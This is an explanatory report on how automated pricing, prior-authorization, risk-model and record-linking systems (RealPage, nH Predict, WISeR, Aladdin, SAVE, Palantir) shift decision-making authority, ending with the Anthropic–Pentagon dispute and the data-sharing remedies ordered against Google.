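RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for apartments. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that landlords supplied records that competitors normally keep from each other, such as the rents tenants actually paid and how many units stood empty. According to RealPage, the software used pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, put the software's reach at 4.2 million homes, about a tenth of rentals in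 US metropolitan areas. After RealPage bought its main rival, Lease Rent Options, in 2017, its customers included more than 95 percent of the landlords in their data who used such software.

The software showed managers two main choices, to accept the recommended rents or to review them. Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 percent of recommendations, while RealPage has said that customers accept fewer than half. Even at the lower rate, the software could considerably influence rents. A manager who cuts a recommended increase from $60 to $50 has formally rejected the recommendation, but may still charge $50 more than she would have without the software.

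Rent-setting software can help landlords forecast demand better, so that they cut rents sooner in a slump and raise them sooner in a recovery. It can also coordinate landlords by recommending the rents that earn them the most as a group.

A hypothetical landlord has a building with 100 tenants, each of whom brings in $1,300 a month after costs. If the landlord raises the monthly rent by $50, four tenants will leave. The other 96 will pay $4,800 more in total, but the landlord will lose $5,200 from the four who left, and so will be $400 a month worse off. If two of the four move to a similar building nearby whose landlord uses the same software, that landlord gains $2,600, and the two landlords together are $2,200 better off. The software would therefore recommend the increase if it maximised their joint profit, but not if it maximised each landlord's own profit.

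Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate these effects using records of more than 37,000 apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with pricing software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar landlords without it. Coordination would have pushed rents up, so this is good evidence of better forecasting. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, landlords with the software charged more and had more empty units, which either effect could explain.

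The researchers therefore compared neighbourhoods. Where more landlords used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Use of the rival software had no statistically significant effect. Coordination could produce this pattern, but so could local differences in landlords' costs, whereas better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The researchers also estimated how renters choose between buildings and calculated rents with and without coordination. Before the merger, the data were more consistent with users of the same program maximising their joint profit than with each landlord maximising its own. The data did not favour joint profit maximisation across the two programs.

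They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected home in 2019. Economists at the White House (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination and estimated it at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. Both figures leave out the effect of better forecasts, so neither is the software's total effect on rents.

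The gain from coordination may be small, because a nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a competitor, according to an article in PYMNTS that draws on work by the economist Luke Froeb, the mathematician Steven Tschantz and the law professor Daniel Sokol. In the example above, if the second building had no empty apartments, its landlord would gain nothing and the joint reason to raise rents would disappear.

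Pooled information can also change prices without collusion, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in a preliminary draft of *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. A landlord who learns that demand is strong may raise the rent purely in her own interest. Calder-Wang and Kim never saw RealPage's code, so they could test whether rents looked coordinated but could not examine how the software produced them. They make no claim about whether any law was broken.

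### What the RealPage settlements forbid

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software can no longer use competitors' non-public data to calculate rents. Developers can still train the model on such data if it is at least 12 months old, but the model can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* adds that RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. The software can accept rents automatically only if a user turns that feature on, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends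 DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. Mondaq reports that the judgment lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four.

These terms should make it harder for the software to respond to what a competitor did last week. They still let one vendor advise thousands of landlords and use public asking rents. The antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash told Common Dreams that the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". That seems too strong, given the limits on using current data, but nobody has yet published evidence of how those limits have affected rents.

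Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, the large landlord Willow Bridge may not use outside software that requires it to accept recommendations or pays it for doing so. It can still use a RealPage product that meets the terms of RealPage's settlement.

Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies deny wrongdoing. Spread over 4.2 million homes, the settlements come to about $86 per home before legal costs. If coordination had added $25 a month throughout the seven years the settlements cover, renters would have paid about $2,100 extra per home. This rough comparison suggests that the payments would not deter a landlord who believed the larger estimates.

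### nH Predict and refused nursing care

About half of the people on Medicare, the US health programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, get their coverage through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The insurers that run these plans often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before paying for it.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth built it and has supplied it to several insurers, including Humana. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about 6 million earlier patients. UnitedHealth, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 for more than $1 billion.

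Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care too early, and his family spent roughly $150,000 on it before he died. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

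A forecast can act as a limit if managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. The health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If managers enforced that target for individual patients, staff had almost no discretion over how long a patient stayed. The court has not yet decided whether they did.

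The case is moving slowly. Judge John Tunheim held that Medicare law overrides several of the state-law claims, but he let claims based on the wording of the insurance policies continue. In March 2026 a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the families' requests for UnitedHealth documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) shows that the parties were still amending filings and preparing expert evidence in September.

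The families allege that patients who appealed refusals won more than 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 6.4 percent of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the ones they reconsidered.

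Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal. The reversal rate among appeals is not an error rate for all 1,000, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they often send documents that the insurer had not seen. The figures also cover all prior authorizations, with or without AI.

A 2024 Senate inquiry found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase, because patients' needs and the mix of requests also changed during the pandemic.

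### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval in advance, but in January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there who want to provide certain services, such as steroid injections in the spine, must either request approval first or have the claim reviewed before payment. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI.

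The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the arrangement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Regional contractors, which are private insurers, still formally approve or deny each claim. But they must follow the technology company's answer, so the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to that company. In this report's terms, the contractors kept formal authority but lost operational authority.

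Private companies therefore made the decision before the pilot too, but the incentives have changed. Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, whereas it pays the technology companies a share of what it saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A company forfeits that share if the patient wins an appeal, which should discourage bad refusals if people appeal. But if people appealed and won as often as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2023, the company would keep its payment for about 904 of every 1,000 refusals.

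Other safeguards may help more. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and companies with poor quality scores earn less. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on every refusal. Experiments on human review suggest that this works only if clinicians have the time and evidence to disagree with the software. The digital-rights group EFF says little is known about the AI systems the companies use.

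CMS argues that it has not changed what Medicare covers, only when doctors must show that a treatment qualifies. It cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful. Health economists at the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save money.

Early results show that the pilot has reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop. The data included patients not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. The effect weakened in the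 second quarter, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the treatments patients didn't receive would have been wasteful.

CMS has not published a refusal rate that would allow a fair comparison with private insurers. Much of what outsiders know comes from EFF, which sued for records in March 2026. Cohen (2026) released about 1,000 pages in September in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, and EFF published over 800 more in October.

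*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's article for Newsweek, describes warnings in the October records from CMS to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. CMS asked the company in Washington state about "denial patterns that raise questions". It threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company, which had missed even an extended deadline for its online portal. Companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

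In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. The letters show that CMS could see the delays and demand repairs within weeks of the launch, but not how individual patients fared. Congress has had less influence. The Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

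### Aladdin and shared models in investment

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, uses a system called Aladdin to manage its own investments and rents it to other institutions. Clients have included its rivals Vanguard and State Street, as well as insurers and pension funds. In 2020 the Financial Times counted $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform from only about a third of its 240 clients. BlackRock no longer publishes a total. Most of this money belongs to other institutions' customers, and BlackRock doesn't decide how to invest it.

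A client loads its holdings into Aladdin, which combines them with market data and models of how each asset behaves. It might calculate that a $10 billion bond portfolio would lose $500 million if interest rates rose by one percentage point. A portfolio manager at the client then decides what to do. Aladdin can also send any resulting trade to the market and check it against limits the client has set, such as a maximum loss.

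A change to the shared model can lead clients to sell by putting them over these limits. Suppose ten clients each hold $10 billion of the same mortgage bonds and each set a limit of $500 million on the loss they would take if interest rates rose by one percentage point. The model estimates that loss at 5 percent, so all ten are at their limit. BlackRock's modellers then revise the estimate to 6.25 percent. To get back under the limit without hedging, each client has to sell $2 billion of bonds, which puts $20 billion on the market at once. Each client chose its own limit and approved its own sale, but the revision to the model determined when they all sold.

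If ten firms that share a model used different ones instead, some would probably sell later or not at all. Aladdin's clients can reduce the risk of selling at the same time by adjusting its assumptions or comparing its results with another model's. A good shared model may also prevent losses that ten poor models would not.

Markets have suffered before because firms used similar models. In August 2007, many funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily within days, apparently because one large fund sold its holdings and the others owned much the same shares. The funds had similar strategies but did not share a vendor. There is no public evidence that Aladdin has caused such a sell-off.

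Financial authorities have become more worried about shared AI models in general. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using the same few models or data sources could misjudge the same risks and trade in the same direction during a crisis. A survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had found that outside suppliers provided a third of financial firms' AI applications, up from 17 percent two years earlier, and that only 2 percent of applications made decisions entirely on their own.

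The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these dependencies and lacked good data. In December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board listed reliance on similar models as one way AI could worsen a crisis. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what would happen and called for stress tests designed around AI.

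EU regulators have gained some power over shared suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, which lets the supervisors inspect those companies directly. The list includes Bloomberg and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group, but not BlackRock. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2022 that investment advisers report which outside companies they rely on for important functions, which would have helped it see how many advisers depended on the same company. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

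### Who decided and who could check

| System | Formal authority | Who probably settled most cases | Public body that could look inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage | Landlords and property managers | Disputed, because acceptance figures conflict | Justice Department during its lawsuit, now a court-appointed monitor |
| nH Predict | Insurers | Disputed, and still before the court | Federal court, through its disclosure order |
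| WISeR | Medicare's regional contractors | Technology companies | CMS |
| Aladdin | Investment institutions | The institutions, within limits that depend partly on shared models | Regulators of individual clients, but none known to monitor the whole platform |

Control moved most clearly in WISeR, where the rules bind the regional contractors to another company's answer. A public body could also inspect WISeR most easily, because CMS wrote the contracts and controls the payments. With RealPage and nH Predict, outsiders had to sue before they could demand internal records, and they could sue because renters and patients knew they had lost money. A saver whose pension fund sells bonds after a change in Aladdin's model would probably never learn of the change, and would have little reason to sue.

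## Governments that link their records

A government can require people to hand over information, whereas landlords and insurers can pool only the records that customers and business partners give them. Each government agency usually collects information for one purpose, such as taxing wages or paying pensions. Officials who join those records can answer questions that no single agency could, but they may rely on facts that nobody had a reason to keep up to date. Both effects are visible in SAVE, the American system for checking citizenship.

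### What SAVE was and what changed

Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for benefits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now runs it. For almost four decades, it mainly searched immigration records. Officials had to look people up one at a time, generally by a DHS number that most US-born citizens don't have and that election offices don't collect.

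In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on May 15 and launched a new version of SAVE a week later. A senior official boasted that his team had tested and deployed it in two weeks, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which investigated the system with ProPublica.

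The main addition was Social Security's master file, which covers most Americans, including those born in the country. It contains names, Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, deaths and citizenship codes. States can now search by Social Security number, or just its last four digits, and can upload an entire voter roll at once. DHS later added passport records.

Sooknanan (2026), the federal judge who heard *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a case against the new system, used the agencies' own documents to describe how a query works. An election office fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these details to Social Security, which reports whether each one matches its file and whether the file lists the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the election office supplied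 only four digits of the number, Social Security also gives DHS the full number.

If the file confirms that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If it doesn't, and a DHS number is available, SAVE checks 16 more federal systems, according to US Solicitor General Sauer (2026) in *U.S. Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*. An analyst then reviews any unresolved case. If there is no DHS number, the automated search stops, and the election office has to supply one or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

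Naturalised citizens are the most likely to have trouble. For example, a woman who got her Social Security number as a foreign student in 2009 and became a citizen in 2019 may still be listed as a noncitizen in her Social Security file, because nobody has to report a change of citizenship until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. SAVE would match her name, number and date of birth to the right file, but the citizenship code in it would be seven years out of date. DHS has a record of her naturalisation, but SAVE may not find it without her DHS number.

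DHS warned in internal documents from July and September 2025 that inaccurate Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results". The Social Security Administration cautioned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but might not be current for other uses.

### How often SAVE is wrong

The government had not released an overall error rate by September 2026, according to the challengers' brief described in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). It does report one accuracy measure to Congress. The Washington Times (2026) found that this measure fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025, and that officials cut the target from 99 to 97 percent. The officials blamed more complex cases and the loss of experienced staff.

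That figure covers only the manual checks and does not mean that 98 percent of the people SAVE flags are noncitizens. So few noncitizens register to vote that citizens flagged by mistake can make up much of the list even when such mistakes are rare, as with the false alarms in fraud detection. Checks by local officials are more informative.

| Place | Voters flagged | Citizens among them | Main uncertainty |
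|---|---|---|---|
| 97 Texas counties | Not published | More than 5% | Some who never replied may be citizens |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | At least 12 | No clear answer for 58 people |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11, about 24 or 65 | Reports conflict |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half | The state had preselected voters to check |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | Apparently 558 | Same preselection, and the final review was unfinished |

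In Denton County, 12 of the 84 people on the list proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, and election workers had registered them anyway. SAVE was wrong about between 14 and 83 percent of the people on the list, depending on how many of the other 58 were citizens.

The Missouri figures look worse partly because the state searched only about 6,000 voters it already had reason to doubt, a group likely to include many naturalised citizens. It also ran the first search before DHS added passport data. When Missouri issued revised lists in January 2026, St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133.

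The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the flagged voters in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver's licence agency. The Washington Times put the number at 65 in May, citing the county, and at a quarter of the list in June.

Sauer told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. If 5 percent of those flagged were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 1,400 people; if half were, about 14,000. The published figures don't show how often SAVE wrongly confirms a noncitizen as a citizen.

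By March 2026, SAVE had also identified more than 330,000 dead people on voter rolls, over ten times the number of potential noncitizens it found.

### Who decides what a flag means

SAVE can't remove anyone from a voter roll. Brian Broderick, whose division runs it, told The Texas Tribune that when SAVE can't confirm citizenship, the state must decide what to do. But the Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the results before sending them to counties, because it isn't an investigative agency. It told county officials to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who didn't respond. Many of those officials didn't know how to investigate a voter's status. The state's driver's licence agency had proof of citizenship for some of the people flagged, but the secretary of state didn't ask for it or tell the counties to ask.

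Texas kept formal authority over its voter rolls, but an old entry in a Social Security file could lead to a voter's removal unless the voter answered a letter within 30 days. Four naturalised citizens described this in sworn statements in the lawsuit. Two had kept their registrations by sending proof of citizenship, and the other two were still off the rolls when they made their statements.

County officials had more influence where they were willing to refuse. Missouri had told them to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while the state checked the results. The election board in St. Louis declined on its lawyer's advice. In Boone County, the clerk, Brianna Lennon, noticed that her staff had helped the second person on her list register at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties then complained to the state legislature. They had the kind of local knowledge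 that Hayek thought no central office could collect, and here the central office had overlooked it.

A wrong flag can also have consequences beyond the voter roll. Officials had referred more than 20,000 names to DHS's investigative branch by March 2026, according to The Washington Times. A state that sends its voter list to SAVE is therefore also supplying information for possible criminal investigations.

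### The court fight over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. They argue that Congress never authorised a master database of citizens and that the government lacks the data to build an accurate one. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after a public outcry over plans for a national data centre. The Act limits when agencies may share personal records and requires them to give notice before using records in a new way. DHS did not publish a notice until the end of October 2025, five months after the launch.

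The government relies mainly on a 1996 law that requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. Sauer argues that this duty implies permission to consult the records DHS needs, and that the law overrides other restrictions on sharing. States also have a legal duty to keep their voter rolls accurate, and five had sued because the old SAVE couldn't answer most of their questions.

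Sauer also argues that the challengers sued the wrong party, since any harm to voters comes from what states do with the results. He says SAVE never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen, but this is hard to reconcile with the agencies' documents, which list "Lawful Permanent Resident" among the possible answers.

On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled for the challengers. She held that the new system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it without proper reasoning or procedure. Her order cancelled the 2025 changes and left the older SAVE in place.

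The government soon faced contradictory orders. To settle the earlier suit by Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio, DHS had promised to keep bulk searches and searches by Social Security number. In July a federal judge in Florida ordered it to honour that promise. DHS restored some of the features for those four states, but the new system stayed off elsewhere (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*).

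Two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused on September 4 to suspend Sooknanan's order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). They held that the government's main arguments about the Social Security Act came too late because its lawyers first raised them after losing. They also rejected the argument that only the states were responsible. They reasoned that states want to use SAVE to check citizenship because they expect the results to inform their decisions, so the federal government could predict what would follow. The third judge, Gregory Katsas, thought the new system was probably lawful.

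In the SAVE database case, the appeals court decided only that the order should stay in force during the appeal. EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database* incorrectly said that the court had upheld the finding of illegality.

On September 25, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed that result, suspending Sooknanan's order until the appeal and any later Supreme Court review are over. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but the majority noted that states may still investigate individuals and that the order kept DHS from helping them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by the other two liberal justices, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to naturalised citizens who might lose their registrations.

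The new SAVE can therefore operate, but no court has made a final ruling on whether it is lawful. Five weeks before the November midterm elections, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for noncitizen voters had not led to large purges, and that election experts expected the Supreme Court's decision to have little immediate effect.

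In March 2026 Trump ordered DHS to use SAVE and other federal records to compile a list of adult citizens in each state. A lower court blocked the work, but in August the Supreme Court allowed it to continue while the government appeals (*Trump v. California*, 2026). States use SAVE to ask about people who have already registered, whereas the federal government would use the lists to tell each state whom it regards as citizens.

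### Tax and health records

SAVE is part of a wider effort. A separate executive order of March 2025 directed agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Supporters point out that separate databases make fraud easier, since someone can tell two agencies different things. Sharing can also spare honest claimants from proving the same fact several times.

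In April 2025 the IRS, the tax authority, agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people who had been ordered to leave the country or were under criminal investigation. ICE later asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. Tax law allows this kind of disclosure only if the requesting agency already has an address for the person, a condition meant to prevent agencies from using tax files to find people. Many of ICE's requests did not include a proper address.

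A federal judge blocked further sharing in November 2025 and later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times. But in a separate case in February 2026, an appeals panel declined to block the agreement itself. An agreement can be lawful as written even if the software that carries it out omits a check the law requires.

ICE also obtained access to Medicaid records in 2025. Twenty states sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria at first barred ICE from using their residents' data. In December he allowed it to receive basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical records. Giving Medicaid a current address helps an immigrant in Dana's position keep her coverage, but it may also help ICE find her or someone she lives with.

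### What Palantir's contracts establish

Palantir sells several agencies the software they use to link records on this scale. In April 2025 ICE added about $30 million to an existing contract for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract papers, the system helps officers choose whom to arrest, tracks people who leave the country voluntarily, and manages cases through to deportation. The IRS signed a deal in 2018 worth up to $99 million for software that helps criminal investigators connect financial records. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though it has not committed to spending that much.

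Contracts like these show what an agency bought and roughly what it was for, but they rarely show which outside records staff can search or how much staff rely on the results. At least one lawsuit seeks records of how officials use the tools.

The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026, based partly on a user guide, that an ICE tool called ELITE shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be current. The site also reported that some of the addresses came from the federal health department. If the report is accurate, the software both predicts where someone lives and suggests where to send officers, so a wrong score could lead them to someone else's home.

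Critics make the broader allegation that Palantir is building a single database of Americans. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the company's spread across agencies could make it easier for the administration to merge their data, and Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation. Palantir denied building such a database and said that its customers control their own data and decide who may see it. The public contracts don't prove the allegation, but they show that several agencies use compatible tools from one company, which would make merging their data technically easier if officials ordered it. Agencies can also join major databases without a central contractor, as SAVE shows.

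### Dependence on a supplier in Britain

ICE did not hold a competition for ImmigrationOS, arguing that only Palantir, which had worked on its case-management system for more than a decade, could deliver in time. A supplier that already understands an agency's data has an advantage that rivals cannot quickly match. British public services have long experienced the problems this causes.

Suppose a hospital group pays its software supplier £10 million a year, and a competitor offers an equally good service for £8 million. Moving the data, rebuilding the screens and retraining staff would cost £15 million. Switching would save £2 million a year, so the group would need seven and a half years to recover that cost. If it plans only five years ahead, it will keep its present supplier, which therefore has little reason to match the lower price.

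In March 2020 Palantir charged the National Health Service in England £1 for its first few months of pandemic work. Larger contracts followed, and in November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a competition for a seven-year contract, worth up to £330 million, to provide a platform connecting hospital data. NHS England says it controls the data and that Palantir may not use them for its own purposes. Those safeguards address misuse but do little to reduce the cost of switching to another supplier. A hospital could export its tables, but the new supplier would have to recreate the links, permissions and actions that staff had built on top of them.

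Leaving a software supplier is easier when the service is small and self-contained. Britain's housing ministry used Palantir's software, which was free for the first six months, to match Ukrainian refugees with hosts, and later replaced it with a system built by its own staff. A department can do this only if it has staff who can build a replacement.

The tax authority had given up much of that skill. It began outsourcing its computer systems in 1994, when it was still the Inland Revenue, and moved about 2,000 staff to a contractor. A later contract, Aspire, had cost £7.9 billion by March 2014, according to the National Audit Office, which criticised the authority for depending on its suppliers' technical expertise. An organisation in that position finds it hard to judge whether a price is fair or a proposed change is necessary. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has become an uninformed principal.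 The authority later set up its own technology company to bring some of the work back in-house.

The Post Office scandal shows why it matters who can alter a system. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. For years it maintained that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely without the branch knowing. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could do so, and that errors in the software could create false shortfalls. The Post Office decided whom to prosecute, but the evidence came from records that another company could alter. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon years after the ruling, while the estimated cost of a replacement rose from £180 million to more than £1 billion.

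An agency sometimes benefits from depending on a supplier. A specialist company may maintain a system better than an understaffed department could. Horizon's victims suffered as much from the Post Office's refusal to investigate as from Fujitsu's access. To keep control, an agency needs logs of every change, a right to its data and configurations in a usable form, and enough skilled staff to understand them.

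### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also use its position to restrict what a government does. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks, partly through Palantir. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

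In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. He also pointed out that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

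Experiments support the technical part of that argument. The AI agents that profiled people from public traces took minutes and cost little, so a practice that was lawful but impractical can become practical without a change in the law.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for illegal mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. An agency might discover during an operation that its supplier interprets a restriction differently, and the officials responsible for the result would then have to ask a private company for permission.

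On February 27, after Anthropic had let a deadline pass, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the department formally did so in early March. Congress had created the power to make such designations mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying through military technology. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth had at first threatened to bar them from doing any business with Anthropic.

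Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because they rested on two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked most of them, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under the second law. The court gave more weight to the military's choice of technology during an armed conflict than to the company's financial losses. Both decisions were provisional, and the litigation continued into August.

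The courts were considering how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Whether suppliers should be able to set such terms is a separate question with serious arguments on both sides. Surveillance laws change slowly, much surveillance is secret, and people who don't know they are being watched can't sue, so a supplier may be one of the few outsiders able to object before the harm occurs.

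Voters didn't elect Anthropic's managers and can't remove them. A company that can veto mass surveillance could also veto a lawful programme that most voters support, perhaps because the programme would be bad for its business. Customers are free to reject a supplier's conditions, and the Pentagon could have let the contract end. The designation went further because it also made refusal riskier for every other supplier.

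One company's refusal may only delay the government if others can do the same work. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement accepted all lawful uses, though OpenAI said it contained protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance wording a few days later. Refusal would be a much stronger check if only one company could do the work, but that company could also block policies that voters and Congress had approved.

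## Orders to share data, and public data

A government that does not want to depend on one supplier can try to create more suppliers by making a dominant company share its data. The United States and the European Union have both ordered Google to give competitors some of its search records, which are most useful for the rare queries that small search engines hardly ever see. Governments can also publish their own data, give people rights over the data their machines produce, or help those who supply data bargain collectively.

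### What the US judgment requires

On December 5, 2025, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share two kinds of data as a remedy for the contracts that had kept queries from its rivals. The first is data from Google's index of the web (*Final Judgment*, 2025). For each page, Google must supply an identifier, the address, a note of any duplicates, the dates when it first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a device-type label. A rival could use this list to decide which pages to collect, but would have to collect them itself.

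Google must also share the data from American users that it uses to build and run two systems: GLUE, which logs queries and how people respond to the results, and RankEmbed, which helps match queries to pages. It does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals. The judgment guarantees only two deliveries of data in six years, and the court will decide whether there will be more. If there are only two, a rival would get no help with queries that first appear after the second delivery.

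Rivals pay Google the marginal cost of supplying one more copy of the data. For five years, they can also buy Google's finished search results, but only for up to 40 percent of their American queries in the first year and a shrinking share after that.

To qualify, a company must compete, or plan to compete, with Google in search or search advertising. Developers of AI products that answer general questions can qualify too, because Mehta did not want Google to extend its dominance in search to AI. Applicants must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and requalify every year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia expects Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily, so some of the benefit will probably go to companies that are already very large. Recipients may not sell or pass on the data without permission. Mehta thought the user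 data would probably contain "highly sensitive information" even after Google applied privacy measures.

A Technical Committee of five experts supervises Google's data sharing. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can question Google's staff, inspect its systems and read its source code, all at Google's expense. It also advises on who qualifies to receive the data, how often Google should deliver it and how to protect users. Google has up to six months to build the privacy measures once the enforcers have settled them.

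*Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that Google has an incentive to comply formally while making the data less useful. It recommends that Google deliver data frequently and that each mechanism be tested before Google adopts it. Its contributors include staff of DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which both stand to gain from strict enforcement.

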